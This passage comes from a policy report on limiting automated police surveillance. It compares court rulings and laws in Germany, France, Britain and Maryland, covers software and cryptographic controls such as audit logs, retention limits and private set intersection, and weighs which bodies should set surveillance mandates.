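The court struck down these provisions because the list restricted the offenses but not when police could begin. Some listed offenses were only preparations for a later crime, which let police start even earlier. The laws also put almost no limit on the data or the methods, so police could in principle search the records of witnesses and victims for statistical oddities and then investigate whoever stood out. The states could not defend the laws by saying that such software was not yet available, because the court judged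 the powers by what they legally permitted, including analysis police might carry out with future technology.

Police need an "identifiable danger" to carry out an intrusive analysis. This means they must have specific facts about what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and who is likely to be involved. For example, they would have such facts if a man had bought a knife and told a friend that he would kill his former wife at the weekend. Knowing that many stabbings happen in his neighborhood would not be enough, because that is only general experience.

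The court then matched the threat that police must show to the intrusiveness of the analysis.

| Analysis | What police must show |
|---|---|
| Very intrusive, such as open-ended searches of unlimited data or software that rates how dangerous a person is | An identifiable danger to life, limb, liberty or the security of the state |
| Less intrusive, because the law restricts the data and methods | Either an identifiable danger to something of considerable importance, or a less definite threat to life, limb, liberty or the security of the state |
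| Least intrusive, because it reveals no more than police could find by hand, or only identifies dangerous places | A use that respects purpose limitation, with some reason for the analysis |

Under this scale, the same law can treat a map of injury locations and a search through everyone's records very differently, whereas a fixed offense list permits every method once the crime is on it. The scale also accounts for how certain the threat is, which the AI Act covers only in its rule about imminent danger.

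The state governments had argued that police have too much data to find signs of a planned attack without automated analysis, and the court accepted this as a legitimate reason. But software is most useful for finding dangers nobody has noticed, and police can't describe such a danger in advance, as the court's threshold requires. The court said lawmakers may allow searches before the threshold is met if they restrict the data and methods enough to make the intrusion much smaller, but more powerful searches must wait until it is met.

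Hamburg's provision became void immediately. Hesse could keep using its own until the end of September 2023, under temporary conditions that came close to a written mandate. Police had to suspect that someone had already committed a particularly serious offense, expect similar offenses that would endanger life, limb or the state, and explain in writing why the data was suitable for preventing them. They could not include data from wiretaps, undercover investigators or similarly intrusive methods.

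GFF, the German civil liberties group behind the 2023 case, has two more constitutional complaints pending against rules in Bavaria and Hesse.

### France's list of things a camera may notice

France limited its system by what the software may detect. A law of May 2023, written for the Paris Olympics, let police and transport operators run algorithms on video from cameras and drones. They could do so only at sports, cultural and recreational events with a particular risk of terrorism or serious threats to people's safety. A government decree that August listed eight things the software could flag:

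- abandoned objects
- weapons
- a fire
- a person on the ground after a fall
- a crowd surge
- a crowd that is too dense
- a person or vehicle going the wrong way
- a person or vehicle in a forbidden area

The law prohibited facial recognition, any other biometric processing and automatic links with other databases. An alert alone could not justify a prosecution or a decision about anyone. The prefect, the national government's local representative, had to authorize each use, for no more than a month at a time.

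Only the choice of events connects this system to serious crime. Most of the eight events aren't offenses, and a man walking the wrong way through a station has usually just missed his exit. In compensation, the software never identifies him. A human operator checks the alert on screen and usually takes no action.

Parliament described the program as an experiment that would end on March 31, 2025, more than six months after the Games. The law did not limit it to the Games, and in April 2024 authorities approved its use at stations near a soccer match and a Black Eyed Peas concert in the Paris area.

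An official evaluation committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior judge, found very uneven results. On the national railway, only 21 of the software's 270 alerts about abandoned objects were relevant.

Lawmakers tried to extend the experiment to 2027 through a transport security law, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. They then added it to the bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps, with a new end date of December 31, 2027. Each extension needed a public vote, so lawmakers acted openly and deliberately. But a sunset clause is supposed to make them ask whether a program worked, and they extended this one despite a mixed evaluation. The government can also add a ninth item to the list by decree, which is easier than changing the law.

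### Who goes on a British watchlist?

Britain has no statute that limits live facial recognition to serious crime. The main limits on its use come from *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a case about a pilot in which police scanned crowds on about 50 occasions. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, brought the case after being near the cameras twice in Cardiff, once while shopping and once at a protest.

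The Court of Appeal ruled the use unlawful because the rules did not settle whom police could put on a watchlist or where they could place the cameras. It held that "too much discretion is currently left to individual police officers" on both points. The watchlist could include suspects and people wanted on warrants, but also anyone about whom police wanted intelligence, which could be almost anybody. The police policies also gave officers no real criteria for choosing a location, such as a reason to expect someone on the list to be there.

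The court also found that the force's data protection assessment was deficient and that the force had not done enough to check whether the software worked equally well for women and ethnic minorities. The court did not require an offense list, a judge's approval or a new act of parliament. Police could comply with much of the ruling by writing better policies, and national guidance followed in 2022. A force can therefore decide for itself to put suspected shoplifters on its watchlist.

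Bridges lost on proportionality. He argued that the court should weigh the intrusion on everyone the cameras scanned, possibly 500,000 people. The judges replied that the effect on each person was negligible and that this was "not a question of simple multiplication". The EU court, by contrast, considered it important that passenger screening could affect a very large part of the population. This disagreement matters for automated policing, where a small intrusion on each of a million people is normal. The British view is reasonable for one evening with a camera van, since nobody is much worse off because a stranger was also scanned. It is less convincing for permanent cameras across a city, because people then cannot go anywhere without being checked.

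The government's consultation on a new legal framework closed in February 2026. The Home Office said it would lead to laws that let all forces use the technology "with greater confidence and more often", so it apparently expects them to support wider use as well as set limits. In May 2026, the New Statesman described the framework as unsettled and incomplete, with no dedicated law in force. William Webster, the biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner, feared that lawmakers would weaken the biometrics provisions in a policing bill that would also merge forces and abolish elected police commissioners.

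Police in London arrested more than 1,300 suspects using live facial recognition between January 2024 and September 2025. British police also run over 25,000 searches a month on recorded images, including video from doorbells and phones. One such search led police to arrest Alvi Choudhury at his home in Southampton over a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, a city he said he had never visited. New rules covering only live police cameras would not have helped him. Webster also warns against holding police cameras to a high standard while accepting whatever shops and other private owners provide.

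### Maryland's offense list

Some American states have put lists of offenses in their facial recognition laws, as the New Orleans council did in its ordinance. Since October 2024, Maryland's police have been allowed to use the software only to investigate certain crimes, including crimes of violence, human trafficking, child abuse, hate crimes, stalking and some weapons offenses. The list also covers criminal acts that pose a substantial and ongoing threat to public safety or national security. This category could arguably include a series of car break-ins, so the list limits police less than it appears to. American courts had similar trouble with the phrase "serious potential risk" of injury.

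Maryland sets stricter limits on police. They can't use the software to identify people in real time, and they can search only driver's license photographs and police mugshots. To make an arrest or get a search warrant, they need independently obtained evidence in addition to a match.

In a case like Porcha Woodruff's in Detroit, much would depend on whether a lineup built around the software's match counts as independent. Detroit's settlement is clearer on this because it explicitly mentions such lineups.

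A 2023 Montana law generally requires police to get a warrant before a search and limits searches for suspects to serious crimes. Maryland does not require a judge's approval, which makes searches faster but leaves investigators to decide whether their own cases involve a listed crime.

### The loosest dimension of each law

Each law is strict on some dimensions of scope and loose on others.

| | Offenses | People | Data | Permitted actions | Place and time | Loosest |
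|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU police data directive | Any crime | Anyone in the data police hold | Reuse needs a legal basis and proportionality | Few limits in the rules on purpose | Storage only as long as necessary | Offenses |
| EU AI Act, live identification | 16 categories, imminent threats, missing people | Seeks named targets but scans everyone passing | Watchlist details left mostly to national law | Confirm a target's identity | Limits in each approval | People |
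| EU passenger records after the 2022 ruling | Terrorism and serious crime linked to air travel | Every passenger in or out of the EU | Listed booking details | Human review of every match | Selected flights within the EU; usually six months' storage | People |
| German ruling, very intrusive analysis | Threats to life, limb, liberty or the state | A threat from known people, though the data can include others | No fixed limit | Analysis of linked databases | A foreseeable danger | Data |
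| French algorithmic video | Eight things, most of them not crimes | Everyone in view, unidentified | Video without biometrics or links to other databases | Alert an operator | Risky events, for up to a month at a time | Offenses |
| Britain after *Bridges* | No statutory list | Categories set by police policy | Set mostly by police policy | An officer decides after a match | Criteria set by police policy | Offenses |
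| Maryland facial recognition | A list with a broad final category | Almost everyone with a license or mugshot | License photographs and mugshots | No live use; a match needs other evidence | No general limit | People |

Some of these judgments are close. Maryland sets no limit on place and time, which is nearly as loose as its rule on people, but a place limit would do less than a limit on people to protect someone whose license photograph resembles a thief. France could also count as loosest on people, since its cameras watch everyone at an event. But they don't identify anyone, and the list of things they flag has almost no link to serious crime. In Germany, the court left open whether lawmakers who require an identifiable danger to life must also limit the data. Until it decides, a real threat from one man might justify an analysis that includes his neighbors' records.

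A city could combine the stricter parts of these laws by taking the AI Act's closed list of offenses without those unrelated to violence, adding Germany's requirement of specific facts about a coming danger, and copying France's ban on linking video to other databases. It would find no equally good model for limiting whom live facial recognition scans, because a camera has to scan everyone who passes to find the person police want. The city would have to protect passersby by using few cameras for short periods and deleting every face that doesn't match.

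## Can the limits be built into the software?

Some limits can be built into the software. If an officer types in a search that the law forbids, the software can block it. It can also delete records on schedule and make a search hard to hide afterwards. But a program can check only the information it receives, and somebody has to be able to change its settings.

### Reasons, offense codes and purposes

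The simplest control is to require the officer to enter a case number and pick an offense from a menu before a license plate search runs. If the menu lists only the offenses in the mandate, an officer looking for a stolen bicycle won't find a matching offense. This stops honest mistakes and some searches made out of idle curiosity, and it records a reason that a reviewer can check later.

A field that accepts any text has the same weakness as Flock's filter on stated reasons, since an officer can type something vague. The software can do better by looking up the case number in the police records system and refusing the search if the case is closed or concerns an offense outside the mandate. But an officer who wants to find his former girlfriend's car can still enter the case number of a real robbery. The software could also require the plate to appear in the case file, but detectives often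 search for cars that aren't in the file yet, so a supervisor would have to approve exceptions.

Purpose-based access attaches the limit to each record instead of to the search screen. *The Seven Sins of Personal-Data Processing Systems under GDPR* (2019) points out that programmers usually give a purpose to a program and treat data as a resource that any program may use. European data protection law in effect requires the opposite: each item of personal data must carry its own lists of allowed and barred purposes. If a plate sighting were labeled "violent crime and missing people", a detective investigating a burglary would not see it in search results, even with a valid login.

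The label no longer protects a record once someone pastes the record into an email, and it restricts use only as narrowly as its wording does. Biega and Finck (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, call the legal duty to specify a purpose largely an exercise in "skilled legal drafting". In their reading, "improving user experience" is too vague a purpose for a streaming company to collect data, but "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely pass. A police force could comply by listing twenty precise purposes instead of one.

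### Did new defaults and approvals reduce FBI searches?

The FBI's use of Section 702 data offers a rare test of such controls, because the government publishes yearly counts. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies also pick up messages to and from Americans, and FBI staff can search the collection for an American's name or email address.

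Until 2021, some FBI search tools included this data unless the user opted out, so an agent could search it accidentally during a routine check. That June the FBI made users opt in instead and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. In April 2024 Congress wrote several of the FBI's reforms into law and banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. Users now need a lawyer's approval for a batch of any size and must write down a justification before searching for an American.

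| Twelve months to November | American search terms used by the FBI | Main change in the controls |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About 3 million | Opt-in default from June |
| 2022 | 119,383 | First full period with the new default |
| 2023 | 57,094 | New procedures for dealing with improper searches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Reform law from April |
| 2025 | 7,413 | First full period under the reform law |

The 2022 figure comes from the government fact sheet *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The later figures also appear in the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the 2021 figure comes from an earlier edition of that report.

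The FBI first reported up to 3.4 million searches for 2021, a figure that included repeats. Starting with the figures for 2022, it has counted each search term once, however often agents used it, and the table uses that method throughout. Comparing the original 3.4 million with 119,383 therefore exaggerates the fall. The FBI also counts all 50 terms in a batch of 50 even if only one belongs to an American, which inflates the count.

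The year 2021 was also unusual because about 1.9 million of the searches on the older count concerned possible victims of foreign hackers. Even without them, the number fell by more than 80% the next year. The new default probably accounts for much of the drop, since it removed searches that nobody had chosen to run.

The 90% fall in 2024 is harder to attribute. ODNI credits technical and policy controls along with "individual caution" about following the new law. Some agents may therefore have avoided useful searches that the law allowed. The count rose 34% in 2025, though ODNI says it rose "slightly."

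The ban on searches for evidence of a crime has two exceptions. One covers threats to life, and the FBI did not use it in the year to November 2025. The other covers legal duties to preserve or hand over evidence. Searches under it rose from 17 in 2023 to 113 in 2024 and 1,081 in 2025, counting repeats. ODNI attributes such changes to the number and type of court cases, and some of these searches help defendants by finding evidence in their favor. Reviewers should still watch this exception because its use has grown so fast.

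The published totals may also be too low. According to a critical commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an undisclosed court ruling faulted agencies for using filter tools to pull up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. Nobody outside the government knows how many searches the totals miss this way. A city should require its software to include every retrieval of a record in the same count, whatever the vendor calls the tool.

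Access became tighter while collection grew. The 2024 law added international drug trafficking to the purposes of Section 702, and a court approved collection for that purpose in April 2025, after rejecting a first application. The estimated number of foreign targets rose from 268,590 in 2023 to 349,823 in 2025. The FBI receives data on only about 3% of those targets.

The law behind the program expired in June 2026. *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026) describes how Congress had spent months postponing the deadline. A last attempt at a temporary extension failed, with opposition from both parties, according to *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Associated Press, 2026). Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that the House had voted 235–191 in April to renew the law until 2029 and require FBI lawyers, instead of supervisors,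 to approve searches for Americans. The Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill.

The collection continued after the lapse because existing court orders allow it until March 17, 2027. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton testified in November that the lapse had caused no substantial decline in the amount collected. An expiry date in a law therefore might not end the activity it authorized. A city could build the date into the software by making the search tool require a new digital certificate each year to start.

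### Watchlists, deletion and sharing

A restricted watchlist limits whom a live system looks for. The software can reject a new entry that lacks a warrant number or an offense from the mandate, which stops an officer from adding a journalist or a neighbor. It can also remove each entry after a fixed time. These controls work less well if police import another agency's list with looser criteria, or if a court cancels a warrant and nobody updates the list.

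An administrator can extend the system's reach without adding a name to the list by loosening the match threshold, which sets how similar two faces must be to count as a match. Suppose 100,000 people who aren't on the list walk past the cameras each day, and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000. Police get 10 false alerts a day. If the administrator loosens the threshold to catch more suspects and the error rate rises to one in 1,000, police get 100 a day. A mandate should therefore fix the threshold along with the list.

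Deleting records quickly limits how far back police can search. On March 10, 2026, San José's city council voted unanimously to cut the storage period for its camera records from one year to 30 days, as police chief Paul Joseph had proposed. The city has 500 of these cameras, supplied by Flock Safety, according to KTVU's *Flock surveillance cameras will stay in San Jose, but vote enacts revisions* (2026). If the cameras record about the same number of cars every day, the change shrinks the database by 92%.

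An officer there can no longer look up where someone drove last summer, but he can still find out where she parked yesterday. The shorter period would probably not have stopped the San José officer who told a suspect where a domestic violence victim's car was. Deletion also fails if someone exports the records first. An officer who saves the results of the same search every month will, after a year, have a year of someone's movements in his own folder, even though the database never holds more than 30 days.

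San José's limit on cameras near houses of worship and reproductive health clinics avoids these problems only if the distance is large enough. A camera two blocks away on the only road to a clinic would photograph most of the same cars.

Software can also block outside agencies from searching a city's records. But those agencies can still ask an officer who has access to search for them, as they did in San Francisco. The supplier may also run the computer that holds the setting. At the San José meeting, Brian Hofer of the group Secure Justice alleged that Flock either changed settings without permission or made mistakes that gave outsiders access to California data. KTVU reported the claim but did not confirm it. A city can avoid depending on the supplier's good conduct by keeping the records on its own machines, but it then has to secure and maintain those machines.

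### Sensors that report only one kind of event

A device that never sends general data leaves much less to misuse. A camera on a station platform could analyze video internally and send only the message "person on the ground, platform 2". Nobody could later search those messages for a face or use them to find out who met whom.

However, these limits are usually set in software, and the device still contains an ordinary camera. A supplier could send an update overnight that makes the device report people who sit on the platform for more than an hour. False alarms also create pressure to loosen the limits. After a few wasted trips, staff will reasonably ask for a picture with each alert, and then for the minute of video before it.

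Limiting the hardware is safer than limiting the software. A wire loop under the road can detect a car, but no software update will let it recognize the driver. But the city loses flexibility, because the loop can't identify a car even if someone has used it to abduct a child.

### Finding one phone among 150,000

Police sometimes need to search data about many people because they don't yet know who they are looking for. HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* describes two men who robbed 16 rural banks in Arizona and Colorado. After someone saw one of them using a phone near a bank, the FBI obtained lists of the phones that had connected to cell towers around three of the robberies. The lists held about 150,000 numbers, and the only number on all three belonged to one of the robbers.

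The FBI had also collected the numbers of nearly 150,000 bystanders. In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014) proposed a way to find the one number without reading the rest. Their follow-up, *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016), summarizes how it works. Several agencies, which in a city might include the police and a court, each hold a secret key.

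1. A database stores every phone number under layers of encryption, one for each agency. This encryption has a random element, so the same number looks different each time and nobody can spot matches.
2. The agencies agree which lists to compare, and each creates a temporary key.
3. Each agency in turn removes its own layer from every entry and adds a new one with its temporary key. The new encryption has no random element. Once every agency has finished, two copies of the same number look identical, but nobody can read them.
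4. The agencies look for entries that appear on every list.
5. If they find far more than expected, any one of them can delete its temporary key, which makes the results unreadable. Otherwise they remove the temporary layers from the matching entries only.
6. They delete all the temporary keys.

The agencies can add and remove layers in any order. The temporary encryption raises a number *m* to a secret power and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime number *p*. If two agencies have the keys *a* and *b*, then

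(*m*<sup>*a*</sup>)<sup>*b*</sup> = (*m*<sup>*b*</sup>)<sup>*a*</sup> (mod *p*)

so both orders give the same result. Here is a small example, with keys 3 and 5, the prime 23, and nine phones numbered 2 to 10. It starts at step 3 and leaves out the original layers.

| Robbery | Phones nearby | The same phones under both temporary layers |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 5, 6, 7 | 16, 19, 8, 14 |
| Second | 3, 6, 8, 9 | 12, 8, 2, 6 |
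| Third | 4, 5, 6, 10 | 3, 19, 8, 5 |

Phone 6, for example, becomes 6<sup>3</sup> = 216, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. Then 9<sup>5</sup> = 59,049, which leaves 8. The agencies see only the last column, where 8 is the only entry on every list. They reverse their layers on that entry and get phone 6. They also learn that a phone that appears as 19 was near two of the robberies, but not which phone it was. Anyone could break keys this small by trial and error, so a real system would use numbers hundreds of digits long.

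The example assumes that the robber carried the same phone each time, that the phone was on, and that the phone companies' lists are accurate. It also assumes that at least one agency refuses to help decrypt the other entries, because the agencies could decrypt every entry if they worked together.

Finally, it assumes that few innocent people were near all three robberies. That is reasonable for small towns far apart, but not within one city. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 phones and each list contains a random 50,000 of them, or 5%. About 125 phones would be on all three lists by chance (1,000,000 × 0.05<sup>3</sup>). Adding a list from a fourth robbery would cut that to about 6. Real movements aren't random, so people who live and work near the banks would be on the lists more often.

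Speed is no longer much of an obstacle. In tests with 150,000 entries, the original program took almost two hours and the improved one took 10.5 minutes. Segal and colleagues also apply the method to chains of phone calls. If everyone has 30 contacts, a search three calls out from one suspect reaches 27,000 people. Their system keeps that list encrypted until the agencies compare it with another list, such as one of phones near a crime scene.

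The method stops police from keeping or browsing the bystanders' numbers, but the software has no information about what happened at the three places. If the agencies enter three protests instead of three robberies, the software will identify whoever attended all three. The check on the number of matches wouldn't help, since a protest might have only one organizer. Segal and colleagues want the procedure to be public even when the details of an investigation are secret, which at least lets critics argue about what kinds of events should qualify.

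### Logs that nobody can quietly edit

An audit log is of little use if the people it covers can rewrite it. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a short code calculated from the entry before it. If an officer deletes an entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. An administrator who held the only copy could still recalculate all the later codes, so the police have to publish the newest code regularly or give it to someone outside the department.

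Secret investigations need another safeguard because police can't publish the searches. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope on public display. Nobody can read the document inside, but its author can't swap it before the envelope is opened. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed that agencies commit to a decision-making program before they use it, then prove that each decision came from that program. Police could not then quietly switch to a looser version, though the original might already be too broad.

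Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed such a system for court orders that require technology companies to hand over users' data. People can add entries to the system's public ledger, but nobody can remove them.

1. A judge who approves an order posts a commitment to it, along with the date when its secrecy ends.
2. The police send their request to the company and post a commitment to that request. They add a zero-knowledge argument, which proves a statement without revealing anything else. It might show that the email address in the request is the one in the judge's order.
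3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, with an argument that the data match the order.
4. When the secrecy ends, the public can demand the order and check it against the judge's commitment.

This would make forgery much harder. In 2016 the authorities arrested a Brooklyn prosecutor accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under the proposed system, a forged order would have had no matching commitment from a judge.

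The courts could also publish totals without revealing any one judge's figures. A judge who had issued 7 orders could split that number into twelve random-looking numbers that add up to 7, and send one to each of twelve appeals courts. No single court could work out the judge's number, but together they could calculate the national total.

Frankle and colleagues admit that technology can't force people to record what really happened. If the police and a company agree to break the rules, they can post nothing. The researchers rely on judges to ask for the ledger entries when the data become evidence in court. That won't help if police use the data to find leads and never mention them at trial. A log also doesn't block anything in advance, so its value depends on whether someone reads it and can act on it.

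### When a trained model gets a new job

Controls on data may not cover the models trained on it. Suppose a city trains software to recognize fights using a year of street video, then deletes the video on time. The software still contains what it learned about how people move. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) notes that engineers can adapt a trained model to other tasks by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new examples. With some clips of people drinking, they might turn the fight detector into a detector of public drinking without using the old video or breaking the deletion rule.

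Europe's general data protection law lets organizations reuse personal data for statistics. Biega and Finck found that training a model on data about many people might count as statistics, although applying the model to one person would not. The law mostly doesn't govern police investigations, but a city could easily copy the same gap into its own rules.

They also consider a possible technical test for whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one: whether the data that improve one service also improve the other. In their example, an outdoor store collects ratings to recommend hiking gear and finds that the ratings also help it recommend clothing. The test would be a poor one for policing, because records that help software predict robberies probably also help it predict shoplifting.

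Removing data from a model is also difficult. If police find that they trained it on records they should not have used, they often have to retrain it from scratch, which can be expensive. Biega and Finck add that outsiders have almost no way to check whether a company's stated purposes match what it does with data.

A mandate should therefore list the tasks for which police may use each model, treat fine-tuning for another task as a new use, and require police to delete the model when its authorization ends. The city can enforce part of this by running only approved versions on its own server, but it can't easily stop someone with access from copying the model and adapting it elsewhere.

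### Who can change the settings?

Someone with authorized access can loosen any of these controls. An administrator can add shoplifting to the offense menu or extend a 30-day limit to 365 days. A supplier can send new software to a sensor, and the agencies that hold the keys to an encrypted database can agree to compare lists from a protest. The officer using the system may not notice the change.

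A city can make such changes harder by splitting control. It could let the police narrow a setting on their own but require a second key, held outside the department, to widen it. The software could also publish each proposed change and wait 30 days before applying it. A supervisor who wanted to keep plate records for a year would then need someone else's agreement, and residents would have time to object.

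That protection lasts only as long as the second key holder is willing to refuse. If the mayor can replace that person, the mayor in effect controls both keys. The city also can't lock the settings permanently, because it must be able to fix mistakes and respond to new laws. Anyone who can make those changes can also widen the system's scope.

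## Who should set the objective and its limits?

No single body should set the whole mandate for an automated policing system, because different parts of the mandate need different kinds of judgment. Voters can decide as well as any engineer whether the system should cover stalking, since that is a political question. Where to set the match threshold for facial recognition is partly a technical question. A judge should decide whether police have enough evidence to search for a particular person.

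Police often decide all of this themselves. According to the ACLU's *Community Control Over Police Surveillance*, police departments in most American cities choose their surveillance technology in secret. The New Statesman reports that each of the 43 police forces in England and Wales largely decides for itself how to buy, test and use AI.

| | Legitimacy | Expertise | Speed | Exposure to pressure |
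|---|---|---|---|---|
| National or state legislature | Elected, and debates in public | Can call experts, but knows less about local conditions | Slow, and often waits for a scandal | Fear of looking soft on crime |
| City council | Elected, and close to residents | Knows the city, but often not the technology | About two years to pass a surveillance ordinance | Police unions and offers of federal money |
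| Police chief | Usually appointed | Knows crime, and sometimes software | Days | Blame for the next murder |
| Court | Independent of voters | Knows the law and the facts of one case | Up to ten years to settle the law on a new tool | Little from voters, but judges tend to defer to police |
| Vendor | None | Knows its product | Days | Needs sales |
| Citizen panel | Depends on who picks the members | Knows how policing affects people, and sometimes the technology | Weeks or months | Often relies on police for information |

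These are rough judgments, and a big city's council may have better advisers than a small state's legislature.

### Should police need permission first?

*Democratic Policing* (Friedman and Ponomarenko, 2015) argues that police should not use a new method until the public has authorized it. Police departments mostly rely on laws that tell them to enforce the criminal law. Legislators passed these laws long before drones or license plate readers existed, so Friedman and Ponomarenko don't think the laws can authorize every modern method.

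They would require a specific statute or a public process such as rulemaking. In rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft rule, invites comments and answers the substantive ones before it adopts the rule. An environmental agency usually has to do this before it changes a pollution limit, but a police department usually doesn't have to do it before it starts recording the license plates of all passing cars.

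A presidential commission recommended public rules for police methods in 1967, but the movement for such rules faded as crime rose. Friedman and Ponomarenko think legislators have little to gain from restraining the police, because far more voters imagine themselves as crime victims than as suspects, and the burden of policing falls mostly on poor people, communities of color and young men. Maryland's legislature made police report on their use of SWAT teams only after officers had raided the home of a small-town mayor and shot his two dogs.

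This explanation also raises a problem for their proposal. If legislators have so little reason to restrain the police, requiring them to vote may just produce a broad authorization. Friedman and Ponomarenko reply that policy changes when the public is informed and has a voice. San Diego's experience supports both sides. Its council approved a very loose policy for plate readers, then revoked it after residents learned how police had used them.

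Friedman and Ponomarenko don't think courts can do the job instead. Judges mostly review police methods when a defendant asks them to exclude evidence. Suppose officers search 100 cars without good reason and find drugs in five. Only those five drivers end up in court, so judges don't see the other 95 searches. Judges also mostly decide whether a method is constitutional, not whether it works or is worth using. In April 2026, for example, England's High Court dismissed a challenge to the London police's policy on live facial recognition. Jorgensen and colleagues report that the court found the policy's limits on officers sufficient. The ruling didn't decide whether London should use the technology at all.

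Friedman and Ponomarenko would still give courts a supporting role, with judges deferring less to police methods that nobody had authorized and more to those a democratic body had approved. Fidler (2020), in *Local Police Surveillance and the Administrative Fourth Amendment*, objects that cities might then write weak rules just to win that deference. Courts could avoid this by refusing to authorize unapproved methods while giving approved ones no extra protection.

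### City councils or state legislatures?

Fidler argues that a city council, or a board it appoints, should make the rules for police technology. She prefers this to letting police write their own rules, which she considers self-regulation. Many departments don't write any. In 2013, only 17 of the 53 Massachusetts agencies that used plate readers had a written policy for them.

A council can ask questions that rarely come up in a criminal trial, such as whether a tool suits the crime or whether the supplier's contract keeps too much secret. It can also act before anyone uses the tool, whereas courts took about a decade to settle what permission police needed to use phone trackers. State legislatures are often slow too, and they tend to regulate technology that voters can see. Twenty-six states had laws on government drones by 2017, but only six had laws on phone trackers by 2020.

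Fidler worries most about political will, since a council that doesn't want to restrain its police can approve everything. Council members may also know little about the technology, and police unions in big cities spend millions lobbying them.

The main argument for state legislation is that local rules differ too much. Law professor Stephen Rushin made this case in *The Legislative Response to Mass Police Surveillance* (2013). A University of Illinois summary, *Better police surveillance technologies come with a cost, scholar says* (2013), reports that the share of American police departments using some kind of surveillance technology rose from about 20% in 1997 to more than 70% in 2007. Departments kept data for very different periods, and many had no policy at all. Rushin did not expect courts to fix this, because they generally allow technology that only makes lawful police work more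 efficient. By that reasoning, an officer who may write down a license plate may also use a machine that reads 1,800 a minute. Rushin therefore proposed a model state law that would limit how long police keep such data and who can see it, while leaving some choices to each department.

Differences between local rules matter most when police share data, because a city's limits don't bind officers elsewhere who search its records. A state law can strengthen the weakest local rules by imposing the same limit on every department in the state, but it can also override a city's stricter rules.

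Cities and states cannot write rules for federal agencies, but they can control what their own officers do for those agencies. San Francisco's police rules required reasonable suspicion before officers investigated activities such as protests, but the city's agreement with the FBI held officers on joint cases to a lower standard. In 2012 the city passed an ordinance that made its own officers, though not FBI agents, follow the stricter rule on joint cases too.

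Federal money can also let police bypass local control. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)* says that police have spent hundreds of millions of dollars from federal antiterrorism grants on surveillance equipment, usually without public debate. New Jersey and Montana have responded with laws that require local approval before police accept such grants.

States and cities can share the work of setting objectives and limits. A 2015 California law requires local approval at a public meeting before a local agency buys a phone tracker. A 2017 bill to cover surveillance technology in general passed the state senate but failed in the assembly. The Policing Project, a New York University center that Friedman founded, has drafted a similar law for plate readers. Its *Comprehensive Legislation on Automatic License Plate Readers* would set statewide rules and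 still require each local department to get express legislative approval. A city could then refuse the technology or add limits, but it couldn't drop the state's minimum protections.

### The ACLU's model ordinance

The best-known model for local control is Community Control Over Police Surveillance, an ordinance that the ACLU promotes. Fidler describes the version in Oakland, California, as a gold standard. Approval there takes four steps.

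1. Notice. Police tell the city's Privacy Advisory Commission that they want to seek money for a surveillance tool, acquire one, or use an existing one in a new way.
2. Impact report. Police give the commission a report on the tool's likely effects and a proposed policy for its use. The commission reviews both and makes a recommendation.
3. Public hearing. The city council considers the proposal at a meeting where residents can speak.
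4. Vote. The council approves or rejects the tool. If it approves, it also adopts the policy.

The second step matters because the police write the first draft. If the draft allows any "legitimate law enforcement purpose", as San Diego's did, a commission of volunteers has to notice the problem and persuade the council to fix it.

The rule about new uses is just as important. Chicago police spent $417,000 of seized money on phone trackers between 2010 and 2016, bypassing the normal purchasing process. Clearview AI, which matches faces with photographs from the internet, gave individual officers free trials. A rule that covered only purchases through the city budget would not have applied in either case.

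Fidler examined the ordinances of thirteen cities and one county. All but New York City's required approval to acquire and use the technology, and ten specifically covered federal funding. Only four expressly banned secrecy agreements with private companies, although such agreements had helped hide phone trackers from courts for years.

Mesazona's *It's Not Easy to Control Police Use of Tech* (2021) reports that a student paper from a Berkeley law clinic found many of the ordinances weaker than Oakland's. For example, residents can sue to enforce the law in Oakland but not in New York City or Grand Rapids. Without that right, residents may have to rely on the city council to act against its own police.

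Early assessments were hopeful. DeGroff and Cahn (2021), in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, found that the public seemed to be learning more about police technology and that cities seemed to be gaining control over it. But their organization campaigns against surveillance, and the laws were still new. Hogan Lovells, the law firm that worked on the report, is more emphatic. Its *Surveillance report* credits "successful jurisdictions" with significant improvements in transparency and accountability. Looking only at successful jurisdictions can't show how often the ordinances fail, and publishing more reports doesn't prove that police misuse the tools less.

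Some critics who want police to give up surveillance entirely fear that a public vote makes it look legitimate. The digital rights group EFF supports the ordinances partly because they let a community refuse a tool outright, but the critics would be right about a council that never refused anything.

The Policing Project's *Authorized Policing Technology (APT) Act* drops some of the ACLU's requirements so that more places will adopt it. That is reasonable for a town that would otherwise have no rules, but a city with an ordinance like Oakland's would gain little. Another Policing Project draft requires legislative approval before police get direct access to private surveillance systems, except briefly in an emergency or while a crime is in progress. A city should add a similar clause that also covers alerts from those systems, since in New Orleans the head of Project NOLA chose some of the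 people its cameras were set to identify.

### What can a citizen panel add?

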